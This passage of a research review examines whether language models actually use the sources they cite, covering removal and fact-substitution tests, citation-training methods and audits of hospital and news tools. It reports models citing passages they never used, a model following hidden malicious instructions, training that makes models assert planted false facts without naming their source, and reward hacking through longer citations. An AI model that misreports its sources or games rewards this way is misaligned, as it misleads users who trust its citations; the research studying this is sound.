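The 14% could also be too high. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the altered passage did contain the claim's words, so Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following instructions when it cited that passage. That explanation is hard to accept for "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't mention the Joker, but four words from another sentence could contain a complete claim. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this happened. The safest interpretation of the 14% is that matching words alone can often be enough for a passage to be cited.

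### Search agents trained on correct answers

A search agent is a model that issues queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again before answering. Developers often train these agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding final answers that match a reference. To test whether this training also makes citations more faithful, Khan and Bhuyan compared three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with the Qwen model all three were trained from. The table shows the attributable rate for previously uncited passages.

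| Collection | Base model (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents improved by more than chance could explain. R-Search was worse than the base model on every collection, but only the 3-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant. Even that result disappears if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, so it is weak evidence that the training did harm.

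The lack of improvement makes sense because an agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage lost no reward. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search, but none of the three agents received any for citing the passage it had used.

The design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily have missed smaller benefits. On Natural Questions, a 7-point improvement would have halved the rate. On RAGTruth, an improvement that large was impossible because the base rate was only 2.9%.

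The comparison also tested the agents outside their normal setting, since all models received the same five passages and couldn't search for more. This kept the evidence equal but may have hidden benefits that appear only when an agent chooses its own sources. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The study included no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. All four models are also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and the planted text was always four words at the end of a passage.

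### Removing the evidence

A more direct way to find out whether a passage influenced an answer is to remove it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for every sentence of the source text at once:

1. The model writes an answer from the full text.
2. A program removes a random selection of sentences and calculates how probable the model now finds the same answer. It repeats this with many different selections.
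3. It fits a formula that predicts the probability from the sentences that remain:

log-odds(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 otherwise. The weight w₁ estimates how much the first sentence contributed. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because only a few sentences usually matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to estimate the influence of 98 sentences. The same calculation works for a single statement within an answer.

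Random selections of sentences work better than removing one sentence at a time when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose a model gives "1889" a probability of 95% if either passage is present, and 60% from memory if both are gone. Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Across the four combinations of keeping or removing each passage, the average log-odds are 2.94 with the first passage and 1.67 without it. The difference, 1.27, is the first passage's weight. The second has the same weight, so each multiplies the odds of "1889" by about 3.6 on average.

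In tests with two small open models, removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest usually lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by simpler methods. It can also locate text that misled a model. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. A checker that looks for supporting passages could miss a source the model misread, because such a source doesn't support the answer.

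Removal tests can miss a model's use of a passage when the model also remembers the fact. If the model would give 1889 with 95% probability even without the passages, both weights are zero, although it may well have read the year from one of them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence in a way that includes this limitation. A piece of information counts as influential only if the original answer agreed with it and several new answers, sampled after removing it, rarely do, so a passage has no influence on a fact the model already knows.

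### Fact-checking after the evidence is gone

A user who asks "Is this right?" is requesting a fact-check, and a model that bases its verdict on the evidence should stop giving one when the evidence is removed. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model reads a claim and a document, decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim, and names the sentences it relied on. A program deletes those sentences and prompts the model again, repeating this for four rounds. The model may also answer that there isn't enough information, which is the right response once no relevant evidence remains.

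The table shows how often models gave the original correct verdict on FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | All evidence present (%) | After first removal (%) | After fourth removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 39 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 47 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83 | 27 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 20 | 1 |
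| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on FEVER | 96 | 86 | 86 |

Deng and colleagues measure the immediate reaction as 1 − (accuracy after the first removal of evidence / accuracy before it). For GPT-4o-mini this is 1 − 39.3 / 87.2, or about 0.55. A value of 1 would mean that accuracy fell to zero after the first removal.

The fine-tuned Llama model had the highest accuracy and was almost unaffected by the removals. Its training examples always included the evidence, so it never learned to withhold a verdict. This doesn't fully explain the 86%, because guessing between "supported" and "refuted" would be right only about half the time if the two were equally common. The model must have relied on its memory or the remaining text. When Deng and colleagues added training examples with the evidence removed, the problem almost vanished.

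Some of the persistence is legitimate, because a Wikipedia article may state a fact in several places, and a model that cites only one of them can still find the others after the first removal. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't always remove all the evidence. The later rounds are therefore more informative, though a document might still contain a relevant sentence that the model hadn't cited.

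*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) avoids most of this difficulty by giving models only evidence written for other claims. Its smaller judge model still reached a verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and its larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts (33 and 17) matched those the models had given with proper evidence. Verdicts persisted far less often than in the first round on FEVER, which is consistent with leftover evidence explaining some of the persistence there, though the models and claims also differ. Even so, a model can return a verdict accompanied by documents that have nothing to do with the claim.

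### Changing the fact

Replacing a fact, as in FaithEval's counterfactual passages, detects cases that removal misses. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a date or number in every retrieved passage where it appeared and asked the model the question again. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value.

The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen family, it rose to 13.3% for the largest model, which had 14 billion parameters. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. The presence of a citation was therefore almost no help in working out whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

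The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model drew 4.6% of its claims from memory when the false date in the passage was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off, presumably because it rejected less plausible dates more often. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave the passage's date, added the one it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this.

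Abbas and colleagues also used their labels to test how well other methods separate claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the text. One method measures how much the answer's probability falls when a passage is removed, which SelfCite and some other training methods use as a reward. It separated the two only weakly, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.67. Entailment models did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the nature of such checks, because a model working from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That would be true of ordinary documents, but they had removed the remembered value from every passage in their experiment, so the cited text contradicted the claim and a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result may have more to do with how poorly these entailment models handle dates.

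### Why use matters to a reader

A reader may not care how a citation came about. Scholars often write down something they know and look for a reference afterwards, which is acceptable if the reference supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to generate it. If the cited page contains good evidence for 1889, the reader can use that evidence whether or not the model did.

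The objection is right about readers who open the source and judge it for themselves. Many don't, and they take the citation as a sign that the model checked its claim against a document. If the model would have written the same sentence whatever the document contained, it made no such check. Abbas and colleagues go further and argue that an unused passage cannot confirm a claim. This is too strong when the passage contains independent evidence, but choosing a source because it agrees does weaken the evidence its agreement provides.

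A citation is weaker evidence if the model chose the source because it matched an answer the model already had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a date from its training and retrieves five passages. Each passage independently gives the same date with a probability of 60% if the date is right and 10% if it is wrong. If someone picks one passage in advance and it matches, the odds that the date is right rise by a factor of 60 / 10 = 6. If the model instead searches all five for a match, it will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% if the date is right and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% if it is wrong. The citation then raises the odds by a factor of only 99 / 41 = 2.4. In either case, the reader sees one supporting page and doesn't learn about the passages that didn't match.

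Real documents aren't independent of each other or of the model's memory. If a model learned a date in training from the same Wikipedia article it now cites, its memory and the citation are one source. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's first findings influence its later queries, so a report can cite every source correctly and still rest on an unrepresentative sample of the available documents.

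Whether a model used a source it cites also matters when that source changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examines legal answers in which a model accurately describes a real case or statute but reaches a verdict that doesn't depend on it. If a later court overturned the case, or a company corrected an error in its files, a user would expect answers that cite the document to change too. A model that answers from memory could keep giving the old answer and cite the corrected document for it.

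## Training models to separate sources from memory

Rewarding search agents for correct answers did not make their citations more faithful, so several research groups have trained models more directly to attribute statements to their sources. Some give the model examples with labelled sources. Others reward good citations or penalize unsupported sentences.

In the reply about the Eiffel Tower, most of these methods would teach a model to separate the note's claim about Delorme from the details the model added, but not to recognize which of those details were correct, like the rivet count, and which were invented, like the works in Lille.

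### One answer from the passage, one from memory

In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained a model to answer each question twice, once from a passage and once from memory. They used the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model. They took the training questions, such as which country borders both Belarus and Romania, from Natural Questions and paired each with up to four kinds of passage.

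| Passage | Required answer from the passage | Required answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| The original, which names Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The original with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| An unrelated passage | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| No passage | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

A model trained without the altered passages recognized 36% of unrelated passages as useless, compared with 99% for a model trained with them. Training on the full mixture also made the model better at following a text that contradicts its memory. It gave the altered passage's answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for a model trained only on original passages. When the passage was altered, the full-mixture model's two answers to a question were identical in only 18% of cases.

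The answers labelled as memory were much less trustworthy. They depended on what the model had just read, which a real memory shouldn't do. The last column of the table covers questions whose answers never appeared in the training examples.

| What the model had read | Correct "memory" answers, all questions (%) | Correct "memory" answers, new answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 7 |
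| The altered passage | 45 | 13 |
| The original passage | 75 | 68 |

The model could recall about one in 14 of the new answers without help. When given the original passage, it reported two thirds of the new answers as memories, so most of these reported memories must have come from the passage.

This happens because the training data always required the correct answer as the memory answer, whether or not the model knew it, and copying the passage was often the easiest way to produce it. A model with this habit would tell the user that the note gives 1889 and that it remembers the same year. The user would take this for corroboration, even though the model had only repeated the note.

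### Citing memory as a source

Researchers can avoid this problem by first finding out what the model knows, then training it to claim only that. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called INTRALIGN. The trained model reviews the documents, then its own knowledge, and writes a list of references before it answers. Each reference is either an extract from a document or a passage the model writes from memory, with a confidence score.

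The researchers built about 1,000 training examples in three steps:

1. They had the model write several passages about a question from memory and checked how many contained the correct answer. If seven out of ten did, the target confidence was 0.7.
2. GPT-4o wrote model answers that combined these passages with extracts from the documents. The researchers discarded those with wrong answers or citations that didn't support the text.
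3. They fine-tuned the model on the rest and gave extra weight to the references, citation marks and confidence scores, which make up only a small part of each answer.

On questions that both the documents and the model's memory could answer, accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 68% with a plain prompt to 76%. The share of sentences with a supporting citation rose from 30% to 64%, and the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.17 to 0.10. Accuracy rose most, from 36% to about 62%, on questions that only the model's memory could answer. A model trained to state only what the documents support would not have given those answers.

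Shen and colleagues also looked for document text that the model passed off as memory. They used questions that the documents answered but the model could not answer alone, so a "remembered" passage containing the answer had probably come from a document. Training reduced the share of such passages from 14.3% to 5.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 11.1% to 10.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers did not penalize such passages during training because they thought a good rewrite would help the reader. Some of the remaining cases may be labelling errors, since models also answered a few questions that supposedly could not be answered from either the documents or memory.

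A citation to the model's own memory provides little protection against invention, because the model also writes the passage it cites. A made-up passage about Delorme's works in Lille would support a sentence about Lille. Only the confidence score could warn the user, and Shen and colleagues tested the score on questions with known answers, not on details that a model adds to fill out a paragraph.

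*Cite Pretrain* (2025) makes recalled statements easier to check by training a model to name the document it learned them from. The model first trains on a collection of documents paired with their titles, then on questions whose answers cite those titles. A restriction on the output lets the model name only titles in the collection, so it can't invent a reference, though it can still cite the wrong one.

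A model that reports its sources could produce the report in several ways. It might reread the document to see whether the answer is there, check whether the answer fits what it learned in training, or use traces of the source that remain in its stored calculations from when it wrote the answer. Only the traces could show how the model actually arrived at its answer. For the year 1889, rereading would always point to the note and checking against training would always point to memory, wherever the year came from. To distinguish these methods, *Context or Knowledge* (2026) alters the stored calculations after the model has answered but before it is asked about the source.

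### Training to quote

Quotes are the easiest restatements to check, because a program can search the document for the exact words. In 2022, Menick and colleagues used human feedback to train GopherCite, a DeepMind model, to support its answers with verified quotes. A verified quote shows that the words are in the source, but a reader still has to decide whether they support the answer.

Later methods tie each sentence more closely to its evidence. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes one, "Attribute First, Then Generate", in which the model selects the relevant parts of the documents, plans its sentences around them, and then writes the sentences one by one. Choosing the evidence first makes the model less likely to write a claim from memory and then find a source to support it, although memory can still influence what it selects.

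Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to mark how each sentence uses its source. After every sentence, the model names a document, a sentence in that document, and one of three relations:

- "Quotation" means that the model copied or closely paraphrased the source.
- "Compression" means that it summarized information from one or more sentences.
- "Inference" means that the conclusion follows logically from the source.

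They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12,540 examples that GPT-4o had labelled and experts had checked. They then used reinforcement learning on another 5,256, with this reward:

R = α × (similarity to the reference answer) + β × (accuracy of the source labels)

Training raised the accuracy of the labels, measured by F1, from 33% to 51%. GLM-4.5, a far larger model without this training, scored 45%. Almost all of the gain came from the first stage, which brought the score to 50%. The trained model named the right documents much more reliably, with an F1 of 92%. It had the most difficulty finding the exact sentence and relation, especially for inferences.

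None of the three labels fits a remembered or invented statement. An earlier set of relations had a fourth category, "Other", which Wei and colleagues dropped because it was rare and vaguely defined. They also removed training answers that amounted to "I do not know". If a model trained this way added the rivet count to an answer about the note, it would have no accurate label for it.

### Pairs with and without invented details

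Another approach is to show the model two versions of a text and train it to prefer the one without invented content. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used this approach to improve summaries by small Qwen2.5 models. They started with good summaries and made a bad copy of each. A program found the names and similar entities, a language model replaced them with false ones, and further rewriting added unsupported information to one or more sentences.

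The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting state. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and p₀ the probability from the frozen copy. Training tries to minimize:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.5 in these experiments. At the start, p and p₀ are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good summary and halves the probability of the bad one, the difference in brackets is log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.41.

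The formula contains nothing about sources or truth, so the model learns whatever most reliably separates the two texts. A heavily rewritten summary also differs in style, which is easier to learn. This may explain why Lakara and colleagues got worse results from heavy alterations. For the smallest model, 77% of statements were supported when the bad copies contained false names and light additions, compared with 71% when the additions were heavy.

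| Model size (parameters) | Before training (%) | Trained on good summaries only (%) | Trained on pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72 | 73 | 77 |
| 1.5 billion | 81 | 84 | 86 |
| 3 billion | 91 | 93 | 93 |
| 7 billion | 95 | 96 | 96 |

The table shows the share of statements that GPT-4o judged to be supported. The pairs helped the smallest model most, but helped the two larger ones no more than good examples alone. The 7-billion-parameter model had little room to improve, so harder documents would make a better test. These results give no reason to expect much benefit for the leading chatbots on ordinary summaries.

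Developers could easily make such pairs for requests to expand a text. For the note about rivets, the good reply might say that nothing else is known about Delorme, while the bad one says the works were in Lille. If every bad reply were longer than the good one, the model might learn only to write shorter replies.

### A reward for the right citation

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the removal test from *ContextCite* into a reward, so that training needs no human labels. A good citation should be necessary, meaning that the model becomes less likely to write the statement when the cited sentences are gone. It should also be sufficient, meaning that the statement stays likely when only the cited sentences remain. Let r be the statement, C the whole source text and E the cited sentences:

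necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Adding these cancels the term for the whole text:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose one sentence in a document gives the tower's date and another is about the ironworks at Pompey. The model has written "The tower was finished in 1889", and it gives that statement a probability of 90% when it has the whole document. The probabilities in this example are invented.

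| Does the model remember the date? | Cited sentence | Probability with only that sentence (%) | Probability without it (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The date | 80 | 30 | +0.98 |
| No | The ironworks | 35 | 90 | −0.94 |
| Yes | The date | 90 | 88 | +0.02 |
| Yes | The ironworks | 88 | 90 | −0.02 |

The correct citation earns a clearly higher reward than the other when the model depends on the document for the date, but the two score almost the same when the model has already memorized it.

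Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could already cite sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then used about 2,000 questions to train the model to prefer answers with these citations over the original answers. Citation F1 on five sets of long documents rose from 73.8% to 77.9%, and to 79.1% when they repeated the best-of-ten selection with the trained model. Answer correctness hardly changed (69.6% against 69.8%).

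The benchmark measured whether the cited text supports the statement, so it doesn't show whether the citations also became more faithful. The training can't remove embellishments, because the two answers in each pair differ only in their citations. If a reply places Delorme's works in Lille, SelfCite looks for the best citation for that sentence instead of deleting it.

The artificial mistakes in *TrueBrief* may be too unlike the errors that models actually make. When Chuang and colleagues made bad citations by shifting good ones at random instead of sampling real alternatives, F1 fell from 64.1% to 41.6% on one of the five sets. They attribute the drop to a similar mismatch between random shifts and real model errors.

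The weak signal for remembered facts is a more general problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that methods for tracing an answer to the context perform near chance at telling context from memory when the two overlap. Abbas and colleagues changed facts in documents to identify claims that came from memory, and compared ten methods on the same claims. The best method compared the model's predictions with and without the documents, but acting on that signal did not make the model report its sources more honestly.

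As with automatic judges, false alarms do more harm when the target is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cited claims come from memory. A detector that catches 60% of them but also flags 20% of the others would correct 30 labels and introduce 190 new errors, raising the number of wrong labels from 50 to 210.

### Rewards checked against the web

The methods so far mostly deal with documents that the model has been given. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models to make fewer false statements from memory. They took requests from real chatbot conversations and collected up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, a larger model compared each answer with the most relevant extracts and gave one of two rewards:

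r = 1 if it finds no contradiction between the answer and the extracts, and r = 0 otherwise

An answer receives no reward if it contains even one contradiction. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this reward reduced the rate of incorrect claims in its long answers by 39%. The number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, so the improvement didn't come just from writing less. The model also learned to answer "I don't know" more often, which led to 44% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects. "I don't know" receives the full reward because it contradicts nothing, whereas ordinary scoring favours guessing.

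The paper defines a correct answer as one that the evidence fully supports, but the reward penalizes only contradictions. A response would lose the point for giving an incorrect completion date for the Eiffel Tower, but not for placing Delorme's factory in Lille, because no web page gives its location. The evaluation was stricter and counted any claim that the retrieved evidence didn't support as incorrect, so its results show that training reduced some unsupported claims about well-documented subjects. They provide much less evidence of this for obscure people and firms, where an invention is unlikely to contradict anything.

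The reward could favour details that nobody can check. If each checkable claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with 10 such claims keeps its reward 60% of the time, and one with 20 keeps it 36% of the time. Adding the Lille factory, which can't be checked, doesn't change these odds, while adding the number of rivets, which can, slightly raises the risk of losing the reward. Chen and colleagues did not report a shift towards uncheckable details, but their reward could not have detected one.

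### Training that removes source labels

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) showed in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that training can also stop a model from naming its source. They wanted a model to treat any statement in a marked field of its prompt as part of its existing knowledge. The original Qwen3-8B rarely did this, and when it went along with a false fact from that field, it almost always cited the prompt as the source.

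The researchers had language models write roughly 10,000 false facts, such as that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates, and many documents that assumed each one was true. In training, the marked field contained a fact, and the model learned to write a document based on it. The researchers then tested the model on false facts that were not in the training set. A judge counted how often the model asserted the new fact without naming the prompt as the source, either in its answer or in the reasoning before it.

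On simple questions, this share rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. An appendix gives lower figures for what appears to be the same measure, 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. The increase is large by either set of figures, and it applies to facts that the model had never seen in training.

The trained models also added support that the researchers had not supplied. A Llama model, given the name of an invented economic theorem and a one-sentence statement of it, credited the theorem to a real economist, Gustav Cassel, and added that a handbook had adopted it in 1931. An OLMo model, given a made-up geological effect, invented both its discoverer and a ten-year experiment that confirmed it. Both answers embellished the user's source without citing it. The models probably learned to do this from the training documents, some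 of which contained instructions to elaborate on the false fact with supporting detail.

How often answers cited the prompt as their source depended directly on what the researchers rewarded. In an early round of reinforcement learning, the reward gave some credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly, and between 78% and 93% of the answers that accepted a false fact cited the prompt. When the researchers removed that credit, the share of all answers that accepted the false fact without citing the prompt rose back to about 54%.

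The labels were harder to remove from a larger model. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 false facts, Qwen3.6-27B followed them about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. It is unclear whether this is due to its size or some other difference, because it was the only model that large in the experiment.

Sutradhar and Roger removed the labels on purpose, but more ordinary training data could have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this. A company history based on a family's note doesn't usually add "according to the note" to each sentence. A model trained on many pairs of notes and finished histories could learn to leave out the source too.

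### What grounding costs

A model can avoid unsupported statements by writing very little. Lakara and colleagues found that longer summaries were less faithful, so they judged their models by the average of faithfulness and completeness. By this measure, their smallest model improved by 3 percentage points, from 62% to 65%, compared with 5 points for faithfulness alone.

Rewarding only the source labels can also make the answer worse. When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for similarity to a reference answer, label accuracy rose from 51% to 60%, but a standard measure of word overlap with the reference fell from 42 to 25. When they kept only the similarity reward, word overlap unexpectedly fell to 12, far below its level before reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training run was unstable, so the exact size of either effect is uncertain.

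Models that learn to decline questions may do so even when they have been given the answer. Aharoni and colleagues examined 73 questions that their full model got wrong and the ordinary one got right. In eight of them, the full model had called the question unanswerable although the passage contained the answer. When Shen and colleagues rewrote reliable documents in the style of Reddit posts, their model refused to answer more often, even when a document still contained the answer. A model might likewise refuse to answer from a user's informal note about a family firm.

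Training that forbids all additions also removes useful background. *TrueBrief* treats any addition to the source as the same kind of error, whether it is a correct rivet count or an invented factory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) does nearly the opposite and rewards a model for using its memory when the supplied text is wrong. When the documents were wrong but the model could answer the question without them, this method improved accuracy by about 23% on average over ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's benchmark counts correct answers, so a model could do well by changing 1887 to 1889 without telling the user that the note was wrong.

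Finally, a model can learn to earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The highest-scoring citations in *SelfCite* tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and the model learned to cite more text instead of better text. The table shows the effect on one of the five sets of documents.

| Training | Citation F1 (%) | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 84 |
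| Pairs with equalized lengths | 71.5 | 106 |
| Pairs without equalized lengths | 60.5 | 153 |
| Equalized lengths, four times as many examples | 64.4 | 195 |

Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations to equalize the lengths. Even with this correction, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 eliminated nearly all of the benefit.

Chen and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit, because a model can't earn partial credit by changing its style. Their results partly support this. A reward based on the share of supported claims lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. But they also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which helped limit the loss under the all-or-nothing reward. That rule should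 have prevented a loss of 22.8%, so they may not have trained both models under the same conditions.

### Designing a three-way test

The methods differ most clearly in how their training would treat the three details in the rivets reply.

| Method | Delorme as supplier, from the note | 2.5 million rivets, recalled | Works in Lille, invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | From the passage | From memory | From memory |
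| Shen and colleagues | Cites the note | Cites memory, ideally with high confidence | Cites memory, ideally with low confidence |
| Wei and colleagues | Quotation | No suitable label | No suitable label |
| Lakara and colleagues | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Chuang and colleagues | Cite the note | Keep, with no correct citation available | Keep, with no correct citation available |
| Chen and colleagues | Allow | Allow | Allow |

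Only Shen and colleagues' method lets the model treat the rivet count differently from the factory, and it depends entirely on the confidence score. To test whether a model can make this distinction, researchers would need details whose possible sources they know in advance.

| In the user's text? | Can the model recall it without the text? | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The text is the only evidence |
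| No | Yes | From memory, not in the text |
| Yes | Yes | In the text, and memory agrees |
| No | No | Unknown, or leave it out |

Researchers have to question the model without the text to fill the second column. Brink and colleagues used three forms of prompt for each name, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that about ten rewordings give more stable labels. Checking whether a fact was in the training data isn't enough, because a model that saw a document in training may still read it from the context. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) makes this point and calls for examples in which researchers force the model to use one source or the other.

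Details that are in both the text and the model's memory need an additional check, because a model can report that the two agree without having remembered anything. Researchers can change the note's date to 1887. If the model then reports that its memory also gives 1887, it is copying the note. The two-answer model from 2022 would often have failed this check when it didn't know the answer given in the passage.

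For details with no source, the test should include both fictional firms and obscure real ones, since Fan and colleagues found that models guess more readily about obscure things than about made-up ones. Researchers can more easily be sure that a detail is invented when the firm is fictional. For real firms, they would need a complete file of what the available records contain, and could then judge only whether those records support the model's details.

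The test should use the kind of request that leads models to embellish, such as "Is this right? Please expand," because a model that correctly labels a one-word answer may not label every clause in a paragraph. It should also score the connections between details, such as the one between Delorme and the 2.5 million rivets, separately from the details themselves.

Overall accuracy would be a misleading score. If 80 of 100 details come from the text, 15 come from memory and 5 are invented, a model that attributes everything to the text is 80% accurate but misses all 5 inventions. Averaging the accuracy for the three kinds would give it 33%. The researchers should also count how many correct and useful details from memory the model keeps, because otherwise a model that only repeats the text would score best. They would need roughly 430 details of each kind per model to have an 80% chance of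 distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 10%.

Developers should retest a passing model after any further training. Sutradhar and Roger's 8-billion-parameter model lost most of its source labels after training on documents about only 100 facts, and its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not reflect this loss.

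## Audits of deployed tools and individual cases

In most of the research so far, researchers chose the texts and prompts. An audit examines a tool as users get it, with whatever instructions and search system the developer built in. The results are more realistic, but auditors usually can't vary anything, so they learn more about how often errors occur than about why.

### Summaries inside hospital records

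In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patients' notes inside the records system of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries covering 445 hospital encounters. To check the summaries, the researchers built an automatic detector that splits each one into small claims, much as the groundedness benchmarks do. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, and physicians checked its verdicts on five more. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinated.

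The 12% is therefore a share of small claims. An average summary had about 60 of them, seven of which the detector flagged.

The detector agreed with the physicians on 286 of the 295 claims in the five summaries, or 97%. High agreement is easy to reach when most claims are supported. If 12% are unsupported, a detector that never flags anything will agree with a perfect checker 88% of the time. If the detector flagged about 12% of the 295 claims, as it did in the other summaries, the corrected rate of unsupported claims could range from about 9%, if all nine disagreements were false alarms, to about 15%, if all nine were missed hallucinations. With only five summaries, one unusual patient could also distort the comparison.

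On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, since the notes from a long hospital stay repeat one another and a good summary may need only a few. But a summary can match the notes the tool used and still be wrong about the patient. For example, it might list no allergies because the only note that mentions one was among those the tool didn't use.

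The researchers also compared 385 summaries with new versions that the tool had written. Only 38% of the pairs had the same meaning. The other 62% don't necessarily contain errors, since two good summaries can select different facts. But a doctor who has checked one version can't assume that the next is also accurate.

In a survey, 98% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 46% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the 46% as scepticism, but it could equally indicate too much trust, since the summaries averaged seven flagged claims each.

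Doctors also make mistakes in their summaries, so a fair audit needs to compare the model's summaries with theirs. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* compared summaries of hospital stays written by a model built into a records system with summaries written by physicians. The model's summaries needed less editing and were at least as complete, concise and cohesive, but they contained more confabulations, or invented statements. The overall quality scores did not differ significantly, so a hospital that looked only at those scores would have missed the additional confabulations.

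A hallucination rate also doesn't measure how much harm the errors could do. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits contained a hallucination. The Epic tool's rate would probably be even higher if it were counted by whole summary. Reviewers gave the errors in the emergency summaries an average score of 0.57 on a harm scale that ran to 7. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm was possible.

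Doctors who review the drafts seem to find them useful. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians used AI-written text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges, and the main concern was missing details, not invented ones.

After its own study of AI summaries, the hospital group NYU Langone linked every fact in a summary to the original note. William Small, who led the study, warns in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the tool can convince clinicians that its output is correct. Links make checking much faster, but an invented fact has no original note to link to. If the software links it to a note anyway, that note won't support it, and only a clinician who follows the link will notice.

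### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a much larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. These assistants had to find their own sources, unlike the tools in the newsroom study of documents about TikTok, which worked from a fixed set of files.

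| Significant problem | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45 |
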